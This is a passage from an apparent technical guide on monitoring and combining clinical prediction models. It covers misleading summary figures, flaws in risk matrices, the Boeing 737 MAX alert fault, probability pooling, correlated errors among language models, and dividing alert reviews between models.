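The trades had not become safer when the figure fell. In April the bank reported an average VaR of $67 million for the office in the first quarter. In May, after dropping the new model, it restated the average for that quarter as $129 million. JPMorgan's task force later found that one of the new model's spreadsheets mistakenly divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average. Since the sum is twice the average, this probably halved the estimate of how much prices were moving.

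Other measures did show the risk. The Senate report counts more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and advisory levels in the first four months of 2012. One measure projected a possible loss of $6.3 billion over a year, close to the eventual loss, but a risk manager dismissed the result as "garbage".

A bank may have good reason to replace a model that overstates risk, and this bank's reviewers had approved the new one. But a reader who sees a figure fall by half needs to know whether the risk or the formula changed. The same problem can easily arise with AI models. A team that switched from counting scores to counting hospital visits without telling anyone would appear to have greatly improved its model, as the Oregon sepsis figures of 2% and 26% suggest.

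The safest way to change how a summary figure is calculated is to use the old and new methods on the same cases for a while. The team can then mark the date of the change on the chart and recalculate older values where it has the data. Extra care makes sense when the new method brings a model back within its limit.

### Coloured risk matrices

Many status colours come from a risk matrix, a table with levels of probability along one side, levels of severity along the other and a colour in each cell. A dashboard team might use one to colour each model by how often it makes mistakes and how much harm a mistake does. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that such a table can give a higher rating to a smaller risk. When frequent events tend to be mild and severe events rare, using the table can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

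In the proof, risk is probability multiplied by severity, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A probability of 0.9 with a severity of 0.2 gives the same risk, 0.18, as a probability of 0.2 with a severity of 0.9. All the combinations that give 0.18 form a downward-sloping curve when plotted. The cells of a table have horizontal and vertical edges, so the boundary between two colours can't follow a curve of equal risk.

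*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) describes Cox's simplest case, a table with two levels on each side. An event is rated high risk if its frequency and severity are both high, low risk if both are low, and medium risk otherwise. Suppose that each scale divides at 0.5, that frequency and severity always add up to 0.75, and that risk is frequency multiplied by severity. An event with a severity of 0.6 and a frequency of 0.15 is rated medium, and its risk is 0.09. An event with a severity of 0.4 and a frequency of 0.35 is rated low, but its risk is 0.14. Every medium event in this example has a risk of at most 0.125, and every low event has a risk of at least 0.125. Dealing with the medium events first would therefore always be the wrong order, and choosing the order at random would be better.

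Cox also worked out what a matrix can guarantee. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post on a blog about organisations, goes through the argument. It starts from a modest requirement, that every risk in a red cell should be larger than every risk in a green one. Two results follow:

- **A red cell can't share an edge with a green cell.** The curve of equal risk through the middle of the shared edge slopes down across both cells. The green cell then contains points above the curve, with higher risk, and the red cell contains points below it. A matrix with red and green cells therefore needs at least one more colour.
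- **No red cell can be in the column for the lowest severity or the row for the lowest probability.** The cell where they meet is green, and the curve for a small enough risk runs through that cell and every other cell in the row and column. A red cell anywhere along them would contain points with less risk than some points in the green corner.

Cox adds two more requirements. A small rise in probability and severity should not move a risk straight from green to red, and cells that contain the same levels of extreme risk should have the same colour as far as possible. A three-by-three matrix with three colours has only one arrangement that meets all the requirements. The lowest row and column are green, the cell for the highest probability and severity is red, and the other three cells are yellow. A four-by-four matrix also has only one valid arrangement, with four red cells in the corner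 where probability and severity are highest.

Even that arrangement guarantees only that every red risk is larger than every green one. If a three-by-three matrix divides each scale into equal thirds, a yellow risk can be as high as 0.67 and a red one as low as 0.44. A green risk can reach 0.33, three times the lowest yellow risk of 0.11, so an overseer who always deals with yellow before green will sometimes deal with the smaller risk first.

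Published risk matrices often fail to meet even modest requirements. In a review of matrices from the Society of Petroleum Engineers, most of the papers had inconsistent colours, and some red cells carried less risk than some yellow ones. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox's work that uses a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both get the top frequency rating, but the first leak's severity is rated negligible, so it comes out as a medium risk, while the second comes out as high. Over a week, the first leak spills 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second.

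It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues tested a matrix on twelve infections that people can catch from donated blood, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation of −0.81, the condition that worried Cox, yet the matrix put no infection in a higher category than one with a larger calculated risk. The researchers found errors only after adding four hypothetical infections based on a curve fitted to the data. The matrix rated two of these, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, as medium, but rated the real TT virus, with a risk of 3, as low. They also found a serious loss of detail, because the largest risk in the "low" category was about 1,000 times the smallest. They advise people to keep using matrices to inform decisions but not to drive them.

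In a comment on the Eight to Late post, Glen Alleman objects to the formula itself, arguing that probability and severity are both uncertain, so multiplying two single numbers is wrong. Alleman's crewed spaceflight programme instead defined the levels for each class of risk in specific engineering terms. The blog's author accepts the point about uncertainty but replies that Cox's results still apply to the many organisations that use a simple formula.

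For an oversight dashboard, I think the practical conclusion is fairly mild.

The overseer can use a colour to decide where to look first. But if the team can estimate how often each model errs and how much harm each error does, it should rank the models by the two numbers multiplied together and show both beside the colour.

### The Boeing 737 MAX alert that could not appear

An overseer may also read the absence of a warning as good news when the warning isn't working. The Boeing 737 MAX has a sensor on each side that measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If the angle is too high, the aircraft can stall. An alert should appear on the pilots' display when the two sensors disagree, much like a dashboard light that signals disagreement between models.

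The alert was a standard feature, but it could not appear on most of the aircraft. The US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* traces the fault to a software fix. Boeing had first told its software supplier, Collins, to link the alert to an optional dial that showed the angle of attack, and then told it not to. Early in 2015, Collins delivered software without the link. That May, Boeing reported that the alert could appear alongside a flag for a lack of valid sensor data, when a comparison would be meaningless. Collins fixed this by making the software check that the dial was on display before showing the alert. This restored the link, and fewer than 20% of the aircraft delivered before the first crash had the dial.

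Boeing tested the fix, confirmed that the reported problem was gone and accepted the software. It discovered the side effect in August 2017, three months after airlines began flying the aircraft, and decided to postpone the repair until 2020. By the time Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, Boeing had knowingly delivered about 200 aircraft on which the alert did not work. It had not told the airlines or the US aviation regulator, the FAA, and its manuals still described the alert. One employee had proposed a bulletin to let pilots know "what they may be missing", but Boeing never sent one.

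Boeing and the FAA both say the alert was not critical to safety. According to Boeing's *737 MAX Updates* (2019), pilots' recommended actions and training rely on primary indicators, not on this alert. The FAA nevertheless told the committee that the alert had to work on every aircraft because it was part of the approved design. Both MAX crashes involved faulty angle-of-attack data, and Indonesian investigators concluded that the lack of a working alert left the Lion Air crew less aware of their situation. It is much less certain whether a working alert would have changed the outcome.

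The case still shows the problem with a display that stays blank when all is well. A pilot who saw no alert could not tell whether the sensors agreed or the alert was not working. On a dashboard, a model's tile may stay green because the model is within its limits, because no outcomes have arrived to judge it by, or because the monitoring program has stopped. These three situations need different displays, each with the time of the last successful check. The team can also feed in a known fault occasionally to check that the warning appears. That test is worth repeating after every software change, including changes meant to fix something else.

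### Which indicator to put at the top

The summary figure is usually an average, a volume-weighted average, the worst case, the number of models outside their limits, or the range between the best and worst models. The table shows each figure for the two months in the earlier example, assuming lower limits of 90% correct for Model A and 65% for Model B.

| Indicator | First month | Second month | What it conceals | When it fits |
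|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 82.5% | 76.0% | Differences between models and how much each is used | Following the models' general quality while their use changes |
| Volume-weighted average | 82.5% | 88.8% | Little-used models and changes of mix | Estimating how many outputs are correct |
| Worst case | 70% | 60% | How many models are failing and how well the rest are doing | A few models, any of which could do serious harm |
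| Count outside limits | 0 | 1 | How far outside they are and how much harm results | Many models with separate limits |
| Range | 25 points | 32 points | Whether the models are good or bad overall | Warning that an average covers very unequal models |

Only the volume-weighted average improved. It is still the right figure for planning work, because a manager who expects 1,220 alerts at a pooled PPV of 9.3% can plan for about 113 true ones. The plain average isn't affected by a change of mix, but it gives a model with ten outputs as much influence as one with ten thousand, so one unlucky week for the smaller model could move the average noticeably.

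The worst case looks like the cautious choice, and for three or four models it often is. With many models, it tends to be red almost all the time. If each model is outside its limit on a share *p* of days, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* models is outside on a given day is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If *p* is 5%, or about 18 days a year, the indicator is red on 23% of days with 5 models, 64% with 20 and 92% with 50. The calculation is the same whether the breaches are real faults or chance variation. Checking several measures for each model raises the figure further. But measures of the same model often go wrong together, as do models that share a data feed, so the true figure will usually be somewhat lower than the formula gives.

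A permanently red indicator carries very little information. If one model has been outside its limit for a month, the colour won't change when a second model fails, and overseers will probably stop looking at the indicator.

Stricter limits reduce the number of false reds but make real declines harder to see. To keep the chance of any false red across 20 models at 5%, each model's chance has to fall to about 0.26%. A model with a normal PPV of 40% and 400 alerts a month would then turn red when its monthly PPV fell below about 33%, instead of 36%.

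The worst case is also unfair to models with short records. Suppose 20 models all have a true PPV of 40% and have each raised 40 alerts. By chance alone, the lowest observed PPV will typically be about 26%, and the range will be about 29 points. With 1,000 alerts each, the range would shrink to about 6 points. A team that displays either indicator should therefore compare it with what chance would produce, or leave out models with too few cases. Another weakness of the range is that it is zero when all the models are equally bad.

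For more than a handful of models, the best default is probably a count of the models outside their limits. Unlike the worst case, the count changes when a second model fails. It also helps to separate a widespread fault from ordinary noise. If 20 models each have a 5% chance of a false breach, one or two breaches are unremarkable, but four or more would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. The main defect of the count is that a model just below its limit counts the same as one that has collapsed. Naming the affected models beside the count, with the largest expected harm first, mostly solves this.

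The count should also include the models that nobody could assess. "2 of 20 outside limits" sounds reassuring, but reporting the same result as "2 outside limits, 11 within limits, 7 not measured" shows readers that the unmeasured models need attention too.

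## Deciding whether to combine the models' outputs, and with what weights

Some dashboards also combine several models' answers about one patient into a single score. Before building such a score, the team has to check that the models answer the same question and then decide how much each answer should count.

### Which models can share a score

Averaging two models' outputs makes sense only if they estimate the probability of the same event, for the same patient, over the same period. A sepsis risk of 60% and a falls risk of 20% average to 40%, which is not the probability of either event. The problem is harder to notice when only the time windows differ. One model might give a 12% risk of sepsis in the next four hours and another a 30% risk during the whole stay. Both estimates can be right, but their average of 21% is not the risk over either period.

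Epidemic forecasters deal with this by first agreeing on what to predict. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) describes a hub that collected forecasts from independent teams. Every team had to predict the same things in the same format, namely weekly reported cases or deaths in a given country one to four weeks ahead. A program checked each submission. A dashboard team can likewise define one event and one time window, then check each model's calibration against that definition. If a model fails the check, the dashboard can show its output in a separate column instead of combining it with the others.

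An overseer sometimes needs one number across different events, such as the chance that a patient will have sepsis, a fall or both. This calculation has its own formula. If the two events are independent, the chance for the patient above is 1 − 0.4 × 0.8, or 68%. If they are not, it could be anywhere from 60% to 80%, so the team would have to test the combined figure as it would any other model.

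### What averaging does to good forecasts

The most popular way to combine probabilities is the linear pool, a weighted average:

*P* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w<sub>k</sub>p<sub>k</sub>*,

where the weights are positive and add up to 1. It seems safe to assume that the average of several well-calibrated models is well calibrated too, but it isn't.

Suppose an event happens to half of all patients, and two calibrated models each give every patient either an 80% or a 20% chance of it. Suppose also that the models' errors are independent, so that among patients with the same outcome, knowing one model's answer doesn't help predict the other's. In 1,000 patients, the results would be as follows.

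| Models' probabilities | Patients | Average | Patients with the event | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 80% | 340 | 80% | 320 | 94% |
| One 80%, one 20% | 320 | 50% | 160 | 50% |
| Both 20% | 340 | 20% | 20 | 6% |

When both models give 80%, the right answer is about 94%, because each model has evidence that the other lacks. The calculation is easiest in odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. A probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. Starting from even odds, each model's evidence multiplies the odds by 4, which gives 16 to 1, or 16/17. In general, if *o*<sub>0</sub> is the odds before consulting any model and *o<sub>i</sub>* is the odds from model *i*, independent models combine as

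*O* = *o*<sub>0</sub> × (*o*<sub>1</sub>/*o*<sub>0</sub>) × … × (*o<sub>k</sub>*/*o*<sub>0</sub>).

The starting odds make a large difference for rare events. If an event happens to 10% of patients and two independent models each give a patient a 30% chance of it, the correct combined probability is about 62%.

If the two models share all their information, however, the second adds nothing and the combined probability should stay at 80%. Most real pairs share some of their information. For two equally good models whose scores follow bell curves, again starting from even odds, the combined log-odds are the sum of the two models' log-odds divided by 1 + *ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between their scores among patients with the same outcome. Two answers of 80% then combine to give 94% if *ρ* is 0, 85% if it is 0.6 and 80% if it is 1.

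The failure in the table is general. *Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) proved that any weighted average of distinct, calibrated probabilities is uncalibrated. Hora (2004) had proved a similar result for forecasts of quantities. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) unified the two results and showed that the combined forecast is too spread out, or underconfident.

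For yes-or-no events and equal weights, the proof takes a few lines. Let *y* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a forecast *p* is calibrated, the average of *yp* over all cases equals the average of *p*². For the pool *P* = (*p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>)/2 to be calibrated as well, the average of *P*² would have to equal the average of (*p*<sub>1</sub>² + *p*<sub>2</sub>²)/2. But

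(*p*<sub>1</sub>² + *p*<sub>2</sub>²)/2 − *P*² = (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²/4,

so that can happen only if the two forecasts are always the same. The gap grows with the distance between them, and Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, likewise finds that the amount of underconfidence depends on how much the members disagree.

The theorem applies to calibrated models, but real models are often overconfident. Averaging their outputs corrects for this by pulling extreme probabilities back towards the middle. Gneiting and Ranjan think this helps explain why linear pools do well in practice.

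### Recalibrating after pooling

Ranjan and Gneiting conclude that a linear pool needs recalibration even if every member is calibrated. To recalibrate the pool, the team compares its past probabilities with how often the event happened and fits a curve that converts the probabilities into those frequencies. Ranjan and Gneiting use the cumulative curve of a beta distribution, which has two adjustable parameters. With both set to 3, the curve turns 80% into 94% and 20% into 6% and leaves 50% unchanged, which corrects the example almost exactly. With both set to 1, it changes nothing.

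Another method averages the models' log-odds and multiplies the result by a fitted factor. In the example, the right factor is 2 if the models are independent and 1 if they share all their information. *Aggregating forecasts*, an online forum discussion, cites research in which the best factor was between about 1.2 and 3.9. The fitted factor also reflects any overconfidence in the individual models, so it can't be calculated from the number of models alone.

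Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, point out that a correction curve fitted once can go out of date, because it corrects the average past error, which may differ from the current one. They update the curve as outcomes arrive. On forecasts of nine exchange rates and US inflation, this generally improved calibration, and accuracy improved most clearly where the original forecasts had been badly calibrated. A dashboard team should at least refit the curve whenever it changes the weights or a supplier updates one of the combined models.

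Combining the underlying data would be better still. Gneiting and Ranjan call this the theoretically optimal strategy, but note that confidentiality and the amount of data usually prevent it. A hospital that holds both models' inputs could try training one model on all of them. If it has only the outputs, it can fit a logistic regression that predicts the outcome from the models' log-odds. The regression estimates the weights and the recalibration together, and gives less weight to a model that mostly repeats another.

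### Why a majority vote can fail

When models give only a yes or a no, counting votes can pick the less likely answer because it ignores differences in accuracy. Suppose a model with 90% accuracy answers yes, while two independent models with 60% accuracy answer no. The majority answer is no. But starting from even odds, the yes multiplies the odds of yes by 9 (0.9/0.1), and each no multiplies them by two-thirds (0.4/0.6). The final odds are 9 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4 to 1, so yes is 80% likely.

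A majority vote of these three models would be right 79% of the time. The best model alone would be right 90% of the time, so adding the other two would more than double the number of errors.

Weights for a better vote follow from the same multiplication. Suppose model *i* is right with probability *a<sub>i</sub>*, whichever answer is true. Its answer multiplies the odds in favour of that answer by *a<sub>i</sub>*/(1 − *a<sub>i</sub>*). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

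ln *O* = ln *o*<sub>0</sub> + Σ *v<sub>i</sub>* ln(*a<sub>i</sub>*/(1 − *a<sub>i</sub>*)),

where *v<sub>i</sub>* is +1 for a yes and −1 for a no. Each model's weight is therefore its log-odds of being right. This is 2.20 for a 90% model, 0.41 for a 60% model and zero for one that is right half the time. It would take six independent 60% models to outweigh one 90% model.

Majority voting works well when the models are equally good. Three independent models that are each 80% accurate reach about 90% accuracy by majority vote. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) shows that majority voting is the best rule if all the models are equally accurate and equally correlated with each other, and if the correct answer is equally likely to be yes or no and equally easy to get right either way.

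Medical alerts rarely meet the last condition. If a model flags a share *s* of real events and a share *f* of non-events, a flag multiplies the odds of an event by *s*/*f*, and the absence of a flag multiplies them by (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*). With the counts given earlier for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, a flag multiplies the odds of cancer by 2.7 and its absence divides them by 14, but a simple vote would give the two answers equal weight.

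The log-odds formula would give infinite weight to a model that has been right in all of its first 20 cases, so the team should use a partially pooled accuracy for models with short records. The formula also assumes that the models' errors are independent, so if two suppliers sell the same model under different names, it counts that model's evidence twice.

Shared errors make simple votes worse too. If the two 60% models in the example always gave the same answer, that answer would win every vote, and the majority would be right only 60% of the time. *Diversity Matters* (2026), which tests models that interpret images and text, describes the general pattern, in which the vote's accuracy falls closer to that of the weaker models as they give the same answer more often.

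### How often language models make the same mistakes

Language models often make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random picks. For 349 models on another set of questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% expected at random.

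Choosing models from different companies reduces shared errors only a little. On the larger set, when both models in a pair were wrong, pairs from the same company gave the same answer about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, after adjusting for factors such as accuracy and size. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

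A majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of the models share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often went against it because the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

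Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models that checked facts, mathematical solutions, computer code and common misconceptions. They measured how correlated the models' errors were, separately for cases where the right answer was to approve and cases where it was to reject. Freely available models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6 in both groups. For repeated answers from one model, the median correlation was 1.00, so taking the majority of three answers from the same model achieved almost nothing.

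At a constant correlation, adding voters stops helping long before the errors disappear. For equally accurate models with accuracy *a* and correlation *ρ*, Li and Hai show that the error of an infinitely large majority vote is

Φ(−Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*a*)/√*ρ*),

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the standard normal distribution. If each model is right 80% of the time and *ρ* is 0.6, the error falls from 20% to about 14% and no further.

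A simpler formula applies to averages. *Hidden Clones* (2026) uses it to estimate how many independent votes a group of *n* related models is worth:

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.591 between different models' errors when they made rough estimates of quantities. At that correlation, thirty models are equivalent to only about 1.65 independent ones. Averaging thirty answers from the same model typically reduced the error by 1% to 2%, whereas averaging thirty unbiased, independent answers would have reduced it by at least 57%.

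Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks when their errors are correlated. With even prior odds and an error correlation of 0.6, thirty equally good models that all gave a probability of 80% would justify a combined probability of only about 91%, but an overseer might well treat the result as nearly certain.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, so part of the correlation comes from the outcomes. Two models that answered 50% to every question would have a correlation of 1 on this measure, even if 50% was a reasonable forecast each time. A more informative result is that all three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points. Averaging their forecasts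 would leave a bias of 11 points.

These figures come from language models and don't apply directly to models that predict illness. But hospital models often rely on the same vital signs and laboratory results, so a faulty data feed could cause errors in several at once. A team can measure the correlation between its own models' scores, separately for patients who had the event and patients who didn't. This avoids the problem in Spiro's measure and gives the figure used in the formulas.

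The number of votes required should also depend on how serious each kind of mistake is. Li and Hai compared majority voting with thresholds based on how serious it is to wrongly approve or reject a case. Setting the threshold this way, while assuming independent errors, cut the average loss by about 13%. Also accounting for correlations between errors brought the total reduction to about 16%. A team with little data on correlation can therefore get most of the benefit by setting the threshold from the seriousness of mistakes alone.

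### What epidemic forecasts show

Despite all this, combining usually beats choosing a model at random. For the Brier score, a simple identity guarantees it. With two models and equal weights,

Brier score of the average = average of the two Brier scores − average of (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²/4.

The last term can't be negative, so the average forecast never scores worse than its members do on average. Krüger shows that the same relation holds for a wide family of scores. The average forecast can still score worse than the best member, which is the comparison that matters if the team already knows which model is best.

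Sherratt and colleagues tested a combined forecast, or ensemble, for 32 European countries over a year of the COVID-19 pandemic. It scored better than 83% of the individual models' results for cases and 91% for deaths. The hub first used the mean of the models' forecasts, but switched to the median because a few very inaccurate forecasts distorted the mean. The researchers later compared the mean and the median, each with and without weights based on past performance. The table gives each version's error relative to a baseline that assumes the latest count will continue. Lower is better, and 1 matches the baseline.

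| Forecast | Mean, equal weights | Mean, performance weights | Median, equal weights | Median, performance weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, 1 week ahead | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Cases, 4 weeks ahead | 1.12 | 1.07 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Deaths, 1 week ahead | 1.81 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Deaths, 4 weeks ahead | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

Performance weights rescued the mean for deaths one week ahead, but the plain median did slightly better without needing any record of past performance. (With only two models, the median is the same as the mean and gives no protection.)

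To examine how many models an ensemble needs, Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, used the same hub's data for five countries to build ensembles of every available size. Accuracy usually improved most between two and four models, then levelled off or improved more slowly. Larger ensembles also varied less, so the choice of models mattered less.

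Becker and colleagues then tried choosing the best 3, 5, 8 or 10 models by their scores over the previous four weeks, with and without extra weight for the better ones. Neither approach consistently beat the plain median of all the models. Mixing different types of model had no clear benefit either, although in theory disagreement between accurate models should help. They advise collecting about four to six models and taking the unweighted median.

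That advice may not apply to an oversight dashboard that combines very unequal models. The hub's models included no near-copies and none that were clearly poor, and Becker and colleagues say that selection might help where such models exist.

In England, one model noticeably worsened the ensembles that included it. In *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*, Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) studied the models that the UK Health Security Agency used to forecast hospital admissions. After the season, they reran the agency's six COVID-19 models for every week and scored every possible ensemble of three. For each model, they compared the average score of the ensembles that contained it with the average for all the ensembles.

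One experimental model estimated how fast admissions were growing and projected that growth forward. Including it raised the ensembles' error by up to 50% around December. The model could give strange results when growth was close to zero, and admissions were fairly flat that winter. But it did better than average towards the end of the season. Excluding it permanently might therefore have been a mistake, and a season-long average would have hidden both the harm and the later improvement.

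For influenza admissions, the average error of the ensembles the agency published was 58% below that of the individual models. For COVID-19, it was within about 2% of the individual models' average, so combining the models made almost no difference to the accuracy of the predicted numbers.

A dashboard team can repeat this test on its own models. With six models there are only 20 ensembles of three, and each model appears in 10 of them. Comparing the ensembles that include a model with those that don't can show that the model is worsening the combined score, even when that score looks acceptable.

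### When equal weights beat estimated ones

*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 50 years of research and finds that simple averages are hard to beat, even with methods that should do better in theory. Forecasters call this the forecast combination puzzle. A common explanation is that the ideal weights have to be estimated, and the estimation errors cancel out the benefit of weighting.

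The case of two models shows when to expect this. Suppose that both predict a quantity, such as tomorrow's admissions, without bias. Their errors have standard deviations *σ*<sub>1</sub> and *σ*<sub>2</sub> and correlation *ρ*. The weight on the first model that gives the smallest average squared error is

*w*<sub>1</sub> = (*σ*<sub>2</sub>² − *ρσ*<sub>1</sub>*σ*<sub>2</sub>) / (*σ*<sub>1</sub>² + *σ*<sub>2</sub>² − 2*ρσ*<sub>1</sub>*σ*<sub>2</sub>).

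If two models' errors have standard deviations of 10 and 11 and a correlation of 0.6, the ideal weight on the better model is 62%. Equal weights make the squared error only 1.4% larger than the ideal weights do. Weights estimated from *n* past cases make it larger by a fraction of roughly 1/*n*, so they beat equal weights only after about 70 cases. With *k* models, that fraction rises to roughly (*k* − 1)/*n*. These figures also assume that the models perform as they did in the past. Becker and colleagues suspect that changing performance is one reason recent scores were a poor guide in their study.

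Equal weights are a worse choice when one model is much more accurate than the other. If two models have independent errors of 10 and 20, the ideal weight on the better model is 80%, and equal weights make the squared error 56% larger. Estimated weights would outperform equal weights after a handful of cases. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the formula for the ideal weights gives the better model more than 100%, which in practice means leaving the other model out.

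The same reasoning gives a quick test for whether to average two models at all. If *r* is the weaker model's standard deviation divided by the better one's, a plain average beats the better model alone only if

*r*² + 2*ρr* < 3.

With independent errors, the weaker model's errors can be up to 73% larger. At a correlation of 0.6, they can be only 23% larger.

Performance weights have also done well with real forecasts. In *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*, Colonna, Nane and colleagues (2022) combined 22 models' forecasts of deaths in 49 states. They tested whether deaths fell within each ensemble's stated ranges about as often as they should. An equally weighted pool failed this calibration test in almost three-quarters of the states. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's median ensemble failed in 12 states, and an ensemble that gave well-calibrated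 models much more weight failed in none.

That result probably makes the weighted ensemble look better than it is, because the weights seem to come from the same year of data as the test. The weighted ensemble's central predictions were also less consistent than those of the equally weighted pool. Still, only 6 of the 22 models had acceptable calibration on their own, so weighting could take advantage of a large difference in quality.

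For a few models with similar records, an unweighted median, recalibrated if necessary, is a sensible starting point. If one model is clearly worse, the team should first check whether dropping that model improves the combined score. It should estimate weights only if it has enough cases to test them on data it didn't use to fit them. The dashboard should show each model's own probability beside the combined one, so the overseer can see when the models disagree.

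## Setting alert thresholds when several models share one reviewer

Someone has to decide how high a score must be to trigger an alert, whether or not the dashboard combines its models' probabilities. Designers usually set this threshold low to miss as few events as possible. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach and blames it for the many false alarms in almost all safety-related workplaces. A low threshold may be reasonable for one model, but when several models share a reviewer, every extra alert from one takes time away from the others' alerts.

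### Dividing 500 reviews between two models

In the earlier example of two hospital wards, eCARTv5 raised 330 alerts, 57 of them true, and the Epic index raised 890, 56 of them true. Suppose one reviewer covers both wards and has time for 500 of the 1,220 alerts. If the reviewer picks at random from the pooled list, which has a PPV of about 9.3%, they will find about 46 true alerts. If they review all 330 eCARTv5 alerts first and then 170 Epic alerts at random, they will find about 68. To find those 22 extra true alerts, the reviewer needs only the model's name on each row and a rough idea of each model's PPV.

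The reviewer can do better still by using the scores to split each model's alerts into two groups at its high-risk threshold. The Epic index's high-risk group has 180 alerts, of which 26 are true and 154 are false. Because the high-risk thresholds were matched on specificity, eCARTv5's high-risk group should have about the same number of false alarms, which at its PPV of 23.3% implies about 200 high-risk alerts.

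| Group of alerts | Alerts | True alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCARTv5, high risk | 200 | 47 | 23% |
| Epic index, high risk | 180 | 26 | 14% |
| eCARTv5, moderate risk only | 130 | 10 | 8% |
| Epic index, moderate risk only | 710 | 30 | 4% |

A reviewer who works down the table will find about 82 true alerts in 500 reviews. "Better model first" is only a rough rule, because an Epic high-risk alert is more likely to be true than an eCARTv5 moderate one. With time for 380 reviews, a reviewer who finished all the eCARTv5 alerts before starting on the other ward would find about 64 true ones, while one who read the high-risk alerts from both models would find 73.

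The general rule is to equalise the value of the last alert reviewed from each model. Let *q<sub>i</sub>* be the chance that the last alert reviewed from model *i* is true, *v<sub>i</sub>* the value of acting on a true alert from that model, and *t<sub>i</sub>* the time a review takes. The best division of the reviewer's time makes

*q<sub>i</sub>v<sub>i</sub>* / *t<sub>i</sub>*

the same for every model. If it were higher for one model than for another, the reviewer could gain by moving a few minutes from the second to the first. A model whose best alert falls below the common value gets no reviews at all. If all the models predict the same event and give well-calibrated probabilities, the team can follow the rule by sorting the merged list by probability. A model that overstates its probabilities would then jump the queue.

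The rule is harder to apply when the events differ in severity. Suppose one alert has a 5% chance of correctly identifying sepsis and another has a 15% chance of correctly predicting a fall. If the reviews take equally long, the sepsis alert should come first only if catching a case of sepsis is worth more than three times as much as catching a fall. Few hospitals have agreed on such a ratio, but clinicians may find it easier to say whether it is above or below three than to give an exact number. They have to compare the benefits of acting, which can be small even for a very severe event if nobody can prevent it.

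Dividing reviews efficiently between wards can also be unfair. In the best plan for 500 reviews, the reviewer sees 56 of the 57 true alerts on the eCARTv5 ward but only 26 of the 56 on the Epic ward. Patients on the Epic ward get less protection because of the software the hospital chose for it, and changing the thresholds can't fully fix that. If both wards had eCARTv5 and it performed equally well on each, the same 500 reviews would find about 102 true alerts instead of 82.

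If the team leaves one group of alerts unread, it also can't learn whether that group has improved. The team could use 20 of the 500 reviews to check a random sample of the unread alerts. This would reduce the expected number of true alerts found by less than one, and the sample would grow each period.

### What override rates measure

The calculation assumes that the reviewer judges the five-hundredth alert as carefully as the first. Research on alert fatigue, the decline in people's response after many false, irrelevant or repeated alerts, gives reasons to doubt that. Most of this research covers drug warnings and reminders that fixed rules trigger while a doctor prescribes or opens a record, so the exact rates may not apply to predictive models. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (Xie, Liu and He, 2026) distinguishes these alerts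 from bedside monitor alarms because the two have different sources and call for different responses.

*Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, van der Sijs and colleagues' 2006 review of 17 papers, found that clinicians override 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. This is the most quoted figure, but it describes systems that are now at least 20 years old. Later counts are near the top of that range. Clinicians overrode 92% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, and 95% of 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi hospitals in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*.

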